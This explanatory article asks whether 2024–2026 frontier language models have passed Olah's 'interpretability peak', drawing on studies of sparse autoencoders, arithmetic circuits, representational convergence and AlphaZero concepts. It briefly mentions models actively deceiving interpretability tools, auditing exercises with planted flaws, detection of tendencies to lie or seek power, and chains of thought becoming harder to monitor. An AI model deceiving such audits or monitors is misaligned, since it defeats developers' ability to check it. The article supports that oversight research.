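# Whether 2024–2026 frontier language models have passed the interpretability peak

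## The interpretability curve and what its peak would be

The interpretability curve is an informal graph of how easily people can understand a neural network's inner workings, plotted against how capable the network is. Chris Olah, a researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, drew it for a talk around 2017. On his curve, the simplest models are easy to understand, somewhat stronger ones are hard, models near human ability are easy again, and models beyond human ability become harder. The high point near human ability is the interpretability peak. It is an open question where the frontier language models of 2024–2026 stand in relation to that peak, and whether the curve describes them at all.

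A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well, so nobody writes the rules it ends up following. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of a system that summarises a financial document. Its makers cannot say precisely why it picks one word over another. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by studying its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes as it handles a particular input.

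The shape of the curve matters mainly because of auditing, in which developers would look inside a network before releasing it, check whether it had learned what they intended, and train another if it had not. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes this idea, drawing on long exchanges with Olah, who then led Clarity, an interpretability team at OpenAI. Clarity tested its progress with a game. One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it classified images containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another had to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. *Interpretability* (Olah, 2021), a prompt for a call for research proposals, gives the purpose as catching unanticipated safety problems, which nobody has thought to test for.

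If networks become harder to read beyond some level of ability, audits will be less effective on the systems that could do the most harm. Hubinger wrote that if the curve is roughly right, interpretability should stay useful up to and including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, though perhaps not very far past it. He added the condition that the network is not actively deceiving the tools.

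### The curve, region by region

A linear regression that predicts house prices multiplies each input, such as floor area, by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficients therefore fully describe how the model makes its predictions. Hubinger puts such models at the start of the curve, where models are easy to understand.

Interpretability drops early in the curve. Olah gave an example in a comment under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a later post on the forum LessWrong. A model that recognises handwritten digits by taking a weighted sum of the pixels is easy to understand, but adding one hidden layer (a set of intermediate neurons) between the pixels and the answer makes it very hard to understand. This stretch is called the valley of confused abstractions. Olah proposed that it occurs because a weak model lacks the capacity to express the concept the task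 calls for, so it relies on a mixture of rough substitutes. A small image classifier with no room for the concept of a dog might combine fur texture, a patch of grass and a certain outline, which would be more complicated to describe than "dog".

Capacity also explains why interpretability rises again after the valley. A stronger network can form the proper concept and no longer needs the substitutes. This part of the curve is based on Olah's comparison of two image classifiers, AlexNet from 2012 and the more accurate InceptionV1 from 2014. After years of studying what individual neurons in such networks respond to, he found the concepts in InceptionV1 crisper and easier to name. He repeated the point in 2021 in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, where he said that weak models often entangle many things and that stronger ones tend to be cleaner.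 The most rigorous support he could offer there was work by Jacob Hilton, which found that features became more interpretable as the training data became more diverse. Olah himself introduced this result as "a little bit different", and the experiment varied the data rather than the strength of the model, which is what the curve is about.

Olah expected interpretability to keep rising until about human-level performance, because up to that point better networks have concepts closer to the ones people use. Past it, Hubinger reports, Olah expected models to move towards "still crisp but now quite alien concepts". An alien abstraction in this sense is well defined and useful inside the model but matches no concept people already have. Models in the valley are hard to understand because they lack clean concepts, while models far beyond the peak have clean concepts that are hard for people to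 learn.

It is less clear how steep that last decline would be. In the comments under Hubinger's post, a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go far better than any person, belonged on the graph. In an answer he called wild speculation, Olah supposed that the program must have abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped that people could still understand them with effort. He pictured the downward slope as abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who can absorb them but take more and more work to absorb. By studying image classifiers, he had already learned more than he needed to know about telling dog breeds apart. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compared interpretability tools to microscopes and telescopes, which bring things outside the human senses into a form people can perceive. He also allowed that there may be a threshold past which a model's thoughts are too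 alien for anyone to understand, and he said that where it lies is an empirical question.

Some people describe the curve as an inverted U, but that leaves out the easily interpreted models at the start. The full curve goes down twice, first into the valley and again after the peak, so a finding that larger models are harder to interpret than smaller ones fits either descent. Telling the two apart requires looking at what the unreadable parts contain, which would be muddled substitutes for concepts in the valley and clean concepts without a human name after the peak.

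### How much weight the sketch can bear

Olah presented the curve as his view, not as a research result. In 2019 he replied to Hubinger's post that it was a pretty accurate description of his views at the time. He was more guarded in a comment under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, where he asked people not to take the graph too seriously and called it "just a vague idea which may or may not be true". He still thought some trend of this kind existed in the vision models he had studied, but he described his observations as qualitative and unsystematic. He also listed several explanations besides limited capacity and suspected a mixture of them.

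Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year after it came out, found the evidence for the climb weak. He wrote that image classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is hard to reason confidently about a concept without knowing how the network builds it. For example, when researchers search with few constraints for the image that most strongly activates a neuron, they get bizarre pictures that don't resemble anything. Filan also objected that a system can use concepts that are easy to understand and still be hard to read. People understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. The curve could therefore describe either how familiar a model's concepts are or how easily anyone can extract them, and the two need not peak in the same place.

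All of the original evidence also came from image classifiers. The 2024–2026 frontier models work on text, and researchers study them with tools that did not exist when Olah drew the graph.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Most current models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so the vector carries earlier layers' results forward to later ones. Much of the research on interpreting language models is about identifying what information this vector contains.

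Single neurons are a poor unit for interpreting a language model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for one property of the input or of the computation. Because most features are absent from most texts, a network can give each its own direction and let the directions overlap slightly, and the overlap seldom causes problems. Each neuron then takes part in many features, which makes it hard to interpret even where the features themselves are clear.

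Training can also favour neurons with mixed meanings when there is no superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a short calculation. Suppose an input falls into one of four equally likely categories, each followed by a different token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on for one category, the model predicts that category's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for two categories, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. The second arrangement predicts better, although the neuron is harder to interpret. A neuron with mixed meanings is therefore poor evidence that a model has confused concepts, which weakens any attempt to place language models on the curve by looking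 at neurons alone.

Dictionary learning is the general method of finding feature directions without labels. Its main form is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the subject model, the one they want to interpret. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

Its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

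x̂ = b_d + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

Here W_e is a matrix of learned weights, b_d and b_e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each feature has a direction d of length 1, and these directions form the dictionary. Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂, plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations. The penalty drives most of them to zero, which makes the code sparse. Sparsity also makes the task possible, because a long list of numbers can be recovered uniquely from a shorter one only if most of the long list is zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, using 8 billion recorded activations.

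In a toy example, a layer has two dimensions and its dictionary has three features, with directions d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (0.6, 0.8). The bias b_d is zero, and the encoder computes x₁ − x₂ + 1 for feature 1, 3 − x₁ for feature 2 and 2x₂ − 6 for feature 3, where x₁ and x₂ are the two entries of the activation. For the activation (5, 8), these are −2, −2 and 10. ReLU turns them into 0, 0 and 10, and the decoder returns 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). The table shows the same steps for three activations, whose average is (3, 4).

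| Activation | Feature activations | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 4, 0, 0 | (4, 0) | 1 | 10 |
| (0, 3) | 0, 3, 0 | (0, 3) | 0 | 10 |
| (5, 8) | 0, 0, 10 | (6, 8) | 1 | 20 |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that a reconstruction reproduces. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the total squared error to the activations' total squared distance from their average, here 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the average activation scores 0.

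The measure is simple to compute but easy to over-interpret. It doesn't depend on whether a person can say what feature 3 stands for, so an SAE could score 0.95 with a dictionary that nobody understands. In a good decomposition, according to Bricken and colleagues, people can say when each feature is active and how it affects later layers, these two accounts agree, and the features together explain a significant part of what the layer does. The score also doesn't show whether the missing 0.05 is noise or something the model needs.

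### Two axes without units

Olah gave neither axis of his graph a unit. The horizontal axis represents model strength and has a mark for human performance, but a model can be far above people at one task and below them at another. Olah used image classifiers to illustrate the climb towards the human level, yet he said in the 80,000 Hours interview that such networks were already better than he was at recognising breeds of dog.

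The vertical axis is even harder to define. One reader of *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* suggested that it might represent the total amount of a model's capability that people can explain, rather than the share. The two can move in opposite directions. If researchers could explain all 10 abilities of a tiny model and 100 of the 1,000 abilities of a large one, the amount would rise tenfold while the share fell from 100% to 10%.

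How interpretable a model looks also depends on what counts as an explanation. Hubinger reported that Olah hoped to turn a whole network into code that people could read, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel but faithful to the original. Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's at Clarity, offered a working test in the comments: the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. That demanding standard could have served as a unit of measurement, but later work has mostly used looser ones. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether their SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recalled the goal of decoding entire models and asked whether the field had "just totally given up on that dream". If researchers lower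 the bar for an explanation, newer models will look more readable even if they are no easier to understand.

With the axes this loose, people can disagree about where the same frontier models stand. One view is that the models are still in the valley before the peak or climbing out of it. Much of what is unreadable in them is then confusion, and stronger successors should be easier to understand with the same tools. The opposite view is that they have already passed the peak, at least in the domains where they outperform people. The unreadable part then consists largely of sound concepts that people lack, and it should grow with each generation. A model could also be at the peak, where a modest gain in strength would change readability very little. Others doubt that there is a single peak, because the pattern may hold only for image classifiers, or because readability may depend more on the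 task, the part of the network and the tool than on the model's strength.

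## The view that frontier models have not yet passed the peak

People who think today's frontier models have not passed the peak may mean that the models are still in the valley, or that they are on the rising slope or at the top. The difference matters for auditing these models, because only on the rising slope can a developer count on the same tools working better on next year's model. In the valley, better tools would only show something confused more clearly, and nobody knows how much stronger a model must be before that changes.

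Both positions appear in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* and the comments under it. The post suggests that models about as strong as GPT-2 (2019) are near the bottom of the valley, with much bigger models somewhere further along. It reasons that GPT-2 might be too small to grasp that "cheese" and "fromage" mean essentially the same thing, whereas a larger model could have one crisp concept for both. This is the rising-slope position, and researchers have since found that Claude models share some concepts across languages.

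One less hopeful commenter put the early high point of the curve at a sparse bag-of-words model, which uses only which words a text contains, and suspected that every model since had gone deeper into the valley. Another suggested that GPT-style models may have little chance of leaving the valley because they learn about the world only by predicting scraped internet text, which is a very odd way to learn about it.

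The post grew out of an exchange with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who doubted that the valley exists in language models. He pointed out that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, the reverse of what Olah saw in image models. The author answered that one-layer transformers belong with linear regression at the left end of the curve, where models are easy to interpret, and that large transformers are in the valley. That answer is consistent, but it shows how easily a result can be made to fit the curve when nobody has fixed in advance where a given model belongs.

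### Patchworks of rules

The best argument that frontier models are still in the valley is based on how language models learn. Training favours any rough rule that improves the prediction of the next token, and then a second rough rule that covers some of the first one's mistakes. A general method will replace these rules only if training can reach it by small steps and it predicts noticeably better. Internet text is full of special cases, so a model could keep adding rough rules at any size. Olah originally attributed the valley to a lack of capacity, which larger models would fix, but this argument attributes it to the training task, which stays the same as models grow.

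Arithmetic is a good place to look for such rules because people know the proper method and can recognise a substitute. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four openly available models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts such as "226 – 68 =". They ran a prompt, replaced one component's output with its output on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. They repeated this for every component to identify a circuit, the subset of the model that performs the task. In this circuit, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, and blocks of neurons in the middle and late layers then produce the answer. When the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation, the circuit still accounted for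 96% of the performance of Llama3-8B, their main example.

Within those layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for the model to answer correctly. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt and found patterns that a person can describe. One neuron was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180. Others responded when a number fell in a certain range or was even. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its pattern slightly more likely, and the model gives the correct answer because many neurons raise its likelihood at once.

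A simplified example shows how such rules can produce the answer to 226 – 68 without subtracting. A rule for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule for results ending in 8 narrows these to 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for results from 140 to 165 leaves only 158. In the real model, the rules raise or lower probabilities instead of excluding candidates, so a few unreliable rules do little harm.

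An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. To test whether the rules cause the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Average accuracy fell by 29 points from 95% on prompts where that rule applied, and by less on other prompts. The researchers also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. The rules explained the model's arithmetic from the earliest copy that was good at it, and the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

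This is close to what Olah meant by a mixture of bad heuristics that is much more complicated than the right thing. The mixture persisted in the larger Llama3-70B, where, as in the smaller models, switching off the neurons whose rules fitted a prompt did far more damage than switching off others. A lack of capacity does not seem to be the cause. Nikankin and colleagues cite studies in which small models trained only on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, learned a proper algorithm. Part of the cause may be that Llama 3 treats any number up to 1,000 as a single token, whereas the method children learn at school needs separate digits. The researchers acknowledge that a model with single-digit tokens might give a different result.

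The result is harder to apply to the frontier models of 2026, because all four models date from 2024 or earlier and none is near today's frontier. People could also say what most of the neurons in the patchwork were doing. The difficulty was how many there were and how they combined. But the researchers defined the types of rule after looking at the neurons, so their method favours patterns that people find natural. They could not clearly identify a pattern in the remaining 9%.

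### Convergence as evidence for the rising slope

Olah expected stronger models to stop needing makeshift concepts, but his evidence came from only a few image classifiers. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) gave a much broader argument that points the same way. They proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

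Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for a model that has to do many tasks than for one that has to do only a few. A larger model is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Neural networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, and they expect this tendency to strengthen with size. The last two reasons would explain how models leave the valley.

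Huh and colleagues measured agreement between two models by listing, for each item in a set, the k items that each model places nearest to it. The score is the average share of entries that the two lists have in common, from 0 to 1. Suppose k is 2 and the item is a photo of a lighthouse with its caption. If the vision model places the photos of a pier and a sailing boat nearest, and the language model places the captions of the pier and a castle nearest, the lists share one of two entries and the item scores 0.5.

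Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks on a standard benchmark agreed more with one another, while the weak ones differed in many ways. One would expect this pattern if models climbing out of the valley replace their own makeshift concepts with the proper ones. The researchers then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, even though many of the vision models had learned without any text.

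The agreement was still low. The highest scores between language and vision models were about 0.16, so with k = 10, the two lists of neighbours shared fewer than two entries on average. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 on a set of 1,024 pairs, so the effect is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference. Some of it comes from the data, because a short caption omits much of what is in the picture, and more detailed captions raised the score. Some ideas, such as a belief in freedom of speech, also have no obvious picture.

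### Tests of the convergence result

Researchers returned to this evidence in 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the size of a model can inflate the usual measures of similarity even where there is nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. If two independent representations have d₁ and d₂ dimensions, each with variance 1, and researchers compare them on n items, the expected sum of their squared covariances is

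d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

and not zero. Wider models therefore look more alike on a fixed set of items. The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A model with 40 layers and one with 24 give 960 chances of a lucky result.

The correction repeats the whole analysis with the captions shuffled among the images, so any remaining similarity is accidental. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a threshold t, which accidental scores exceed only about 5% of the time. A measured score s becomes (s − t) / (1 − t), or zero if s is below t. With a threshold of 0.3, a raw score of 0.4 would become about 0.14.

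Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, following the original procedure. With measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, most of the trend toward greater similarity in more capable models disappeared. For linear centered kernel alignment, a common measure of this kind, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models are therefore more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the hypothesis, not a refutation. The result is consistent with *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which found a link between performance and similarity only with the nearest-neighbour measure.

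*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend in that measure became much weaker when the set of images and captions grew from 1,024 pairs to a million. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) offers a partial defence. In a larger set, an item's ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to it, so two models have to agree on finer distinctions to get the same score. At least part of the decline therefore comes from a harder test. The defence is reasonable, but it means that the original result concerned fairly coarse distinctions, such as telling a lighthouse from a castle rather than from another lighthouse.

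*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend does extend to newer language models when the captions are informative enough, but that agreement between language and vision models remained far below agreement between two models of the same kind. This is moderate support for the rising slope, since stronger models do become more alike in one respect, even after the correction for size. However, the replication by Gröger and colleagues used language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which date from 2022 and 2023, so any conclusion about the 2026 frontier is an extrapolation.

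### From agreement among models to agreement with people

Even perfect agreement among models would not show that people can understand them. On Olah's account, models past the peak have crisp concepts that people lack, and several strong models could arrive at the same ones. This fits the explanation Huh and colleagues propose, in which models converge on the structure of the world rather than on the human view of it. If human concepts only approximate that structure, a strong enough model would move past them to more accurate ones. Models could therefore converge whether they are still approaching the peak or already past it.

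Huh and colleagues reply that brains and neural networks face the same problem of finding structure in images and text, and often solve it in similar ways. They cite studies in which vision models resemble the brain's visual system. They also note that language models trained only on text place colours at distances from one another that closely match human perception. Earlier work had found that this match improves with model size. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) builds on this reply to predict that if brains share the representation that models are approaching, whatever brings models closer to it should also bring them closer to brains.

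*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) offers a more direct test by comparing models with people's judgments of which terms are more similar to each other. Even small language models had internal representations that matched those judgments very well, and model size was not the main factor. Agreement in the models' answers did rise with size, but only the largest models tested reached the level of the internal representations. Generalizing from models to people therefore seems sound for everyday words. The result gives little support to a climb, however, because the small models were already near the top. The same work reports that vision models still show limited agreement with human similarity judgments, which is a problem for the curve because Olah based the climb on vision models.

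Huh and colleagues concede that models may also become human-like because researchers often set out to build systems that imitate human reasoning, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Training language models on text that people wrote using their own concepts adds to this effect. Resemblance that comes from these choices is just as useful for interpreting today's models, but it could fade if developers came to rely less on human writing.

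A more basic objection from philosophers is that similarity scores cannot settle what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem. Suppose a direction in a model is active for dogs and also for foxes at dusk. It might stand for "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or stand for "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. A second model with the same pattern of activity would match the first perfectly on either reading. The interpretability curve depends on which reading is right, because only "dog" is a concept that people have. The paper recommends studying how a model uses a representation in a task, which would mean changing the representation and observing the effect, as Nikankin and colleagues did with neurons.

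*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different kinds of model are aligned but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence in terms of a probability distribution over events in the world. The paper argues that such a distribution is not itself a representation, so representations cannot be converging to it. This argument does not dispute the measured agreement, but it removes a reason to expect the agreement to continue until models share a single, complete picture of the world.

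### Amodei's timetable

Where models stand on the curve also affects how much time researchers have to learn to interpret them. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. His long-term aim is a check-up, similar to a brain scan, that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems in a state-of-the-art model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

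Amodei's optimism came mainly from two recent advances. Researchers could trace some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer, and they had begun to test their tools on deliberately flawed models. In one exercise, a team planted a problem in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Amodei also acknowledged that much was still missing. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

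His own dates make the race hard to win. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but he bet on a reliable scan arriving between 2030 and 2035. He hoped that export controls on chips might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. That would not cover the gap, so much depends on partial tools working on very strong models in the meantime. If models have not yet passed the peak, these tools would have an advantage, because the concepts they look for would become cleaner as the models improved. This is compatible with his warning that bigger models are more complicated, because a model can have many more concepts while each one becomes clearer.

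Not everyone shared Amodei's mood. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, written by a blogger rather than a researcher in the field, describes high spirits after researchers extracted the first features from a model with 512 neurons, but says that by 2024–2025 everyone was "back to feeling confused and miserable". As of October 2026, neither of Amodei's forecasts can be judged a failure, because the goal for 2027 is not yet due and the period he gave for a reliable scan begins in 2030.

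## The view that frontier models are already past the peak

The opposite view applies Olah's curve to current models. If networks become harder to understand once they exceed human ability, and some 2026 models exceed nearly everyone in certain domains, then their concepts in those domains should already be growing alien to humans. Interpretability tools would then lose the most effectiveness where a model is strongest.

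It is hard to find anyone who asserts this outright. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* noted that GPT-3 (2020) was "already superhuman in some respects", but expressed uncertainty about where that put it on the curve. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that people cannot fully explain their own decisions and that frontier models are now about as complex as human thought, so fully explaining a model's reasoning is probably intractable. This argument is pessimistic about interpretability, but it doesn't place models past the peak, because models close to the human level should be the easiest to interpret on Olah's curve.

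*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay about future systems, makes the most detailed case for alien concepts. It gives three reasons to expect them. There may be many workable ways of dividing up the world, and people's way reflects their own needs and brains. Some difficult tasks may call for better concepts than people have. The world may also be very different from how people picture it, so a system that models it more accurately would move away from that picture. The essay considers the objection that unfamiliar concepts can take a lot of computation to use, as quantum mechanics does for working out a cannonball's path. It replies that this matters less to a more advanced system, and that a good new concept can reduce the computation needed to solve many problems.

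A weakness in the argument is that a system can outperform people without having any concepts they lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have as three possible sources of superhuman ability. Early chess engines relied on computing power, combining human chess knowledge supplied by their programmers with the ability to examine far more positions than the champions they beat. High scores alone therefore cannot show that a model's concepts have become alien.

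### Where models stand relative to people

Results in mathematics strongly support the claim that some models exceed nearly everyone in certain domains. In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and had then solved the only one that no AI had solved. There is similar evidence for persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

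Models still need people for open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced a system that could, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

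Even the mathematics result does not show how the model reached its answers. It might have formed concepts that no mathematician has, or it might have combined known techniques from more fields than any one person masters. Either could produce the same score, but only new concepts would make the model harder to interpret in the way Olah described.

### One model on both sides of the peak

These results also show how uneven a model's abilities can be. In the same month as its FrontierMath score, GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Whether the model falls short of people on this test therefore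 depends partly on the software used with it.

If the curve applies to each domain separately, the same model can be past the peak in one domain and short of it in another. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* supports this by dividing concepts into three kinds. For everyday objects, it argues that a decline after the peak is unlikely, because once a system can reliably recognise dogs, there may be no better method than using the features people use. For mathematics and basic physics, it argues that alien concepts are very likely. People have replaced the ancient Greeks' ideas about fundamental physics, but not their idea of a dog. The third kind is specialised concepts that exist only because of a particular activity, such as "pawn" in chess. The essay predicts that advanced systems will invent many of these in areas where people have never formed concepts.

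Current models could be spread across even more of the curve. The Llama models that Nikankin and colleagues studied do arithmetic with a patchwork of rules, which looks like the valley, while language models' representations of everyday words closely match human judgments. Persuasion is harder to place on the curve, because a model may persuade better than experts while using ideas about motives and emotions that are common in the human writing it learned from.

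A single average across all of a model's features could therefore mislead an auditor. If a model has many more features for everyday matters than for advanced mathematics, the average could stay high while its mathematical concepts became unreadable.

### Written reasoning and internal computation

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reports that this text is becoming harder to monitor, including OpenAI's on GPT-6 Astra, do not by themselves show that models have passed the peak, because Olah's curve is about the concepts and computations inside a model rather than the text it writes.

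Either a model's text or its activations can be easy to understand when the other is not. A Llama model can write the answer to a subtraction in ordinary digits even though hundreds of neurons with overlapping rules produced it. Conversely, a model could write in clipped phrases or private abbreviations while its activations contained ordinary concepts. Developers can also change the style of the text, for instance by rewarding shorter reasoning, without giving the model any new concepts.

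Hard-to-follow text could still hint at an alien abstraction. If a model repeatedly used an invented term that its readers could not translate, the term might stand for such an abstraction, or it might be shorthand for something familiar. Researchers would have to look at the activations to find out.

### Human concepts in a superhuman chess program

DeepMind's AlphaZero writes no reasoning, so researchers have to study its internals. It learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and is much stronger than the best human players. Its neural network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Nothing in its training rewarded human-like concepts, so it is well suited to a search for alien concepts.

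McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first looked for familiar chess concepts in the network. They trained linear probes, which predict the value of a concept, such as king safety, from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for them. The probes could recover many human concepts at least in part. The values the network placed on the pieces also converged to those usually taught to chess players.

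One of their results looks like the curve. As AlphaZero became stronger during training, the match between its activations and Stockfish's score for threats rose and later fell. One would expect this if the network first learned the human concept and then moved beyond it.

A less exotic explanation, however, is that AlphaZero's network improved on Stockfish's formula for threats in a way that a chess player would readily understand. Something similar seems to have happened with Stockfish's total score. Stockfish searches further ahead when pieces are being exchanged, so its formulas do not need to anticipate the outcome, but AlphaZero's network seems to do some of that anticipation itself. McGrath and colleagues examined the 12 positions in which a probe for the total score was most wrong in White's favour, and in every one White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. The researchers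 also extracted patterns from the network without using human concepts, and most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

### Finding concepts that people lack

Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people do not. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations that gives rise to a plan. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. Such positions are likely to involve something the program learned late in training.

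For each position, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines its search had considered. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that scored the chosen line higher at every step. The score is the dot product v · z, where z is the network's activation. Suppose a layer has three dimensions, with activation (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) on the weaker one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 3, so it fits. When a plan works by avoiding something, they looked instead for a vector that scored the chosen line lower.

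This procedure produces many vectors that are useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers filtered them. They first checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They chose a version that picked the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept, then trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For the concepts they kept, this training helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

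The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and derived a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions in each set:

novelty = squared error with human directions − squared error with AlphaZero directions

With errors of 0.30 and 0.25, for example, the novelty would be 0.05. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

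They had some evidence that there was something new to find. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games, even though the board positions were about equally varied. But the novelty filter measures what appears in human games, which can differ from what people understand, so a plan that grandmasters know but rarely play could also count as new.

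### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, without a name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

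| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

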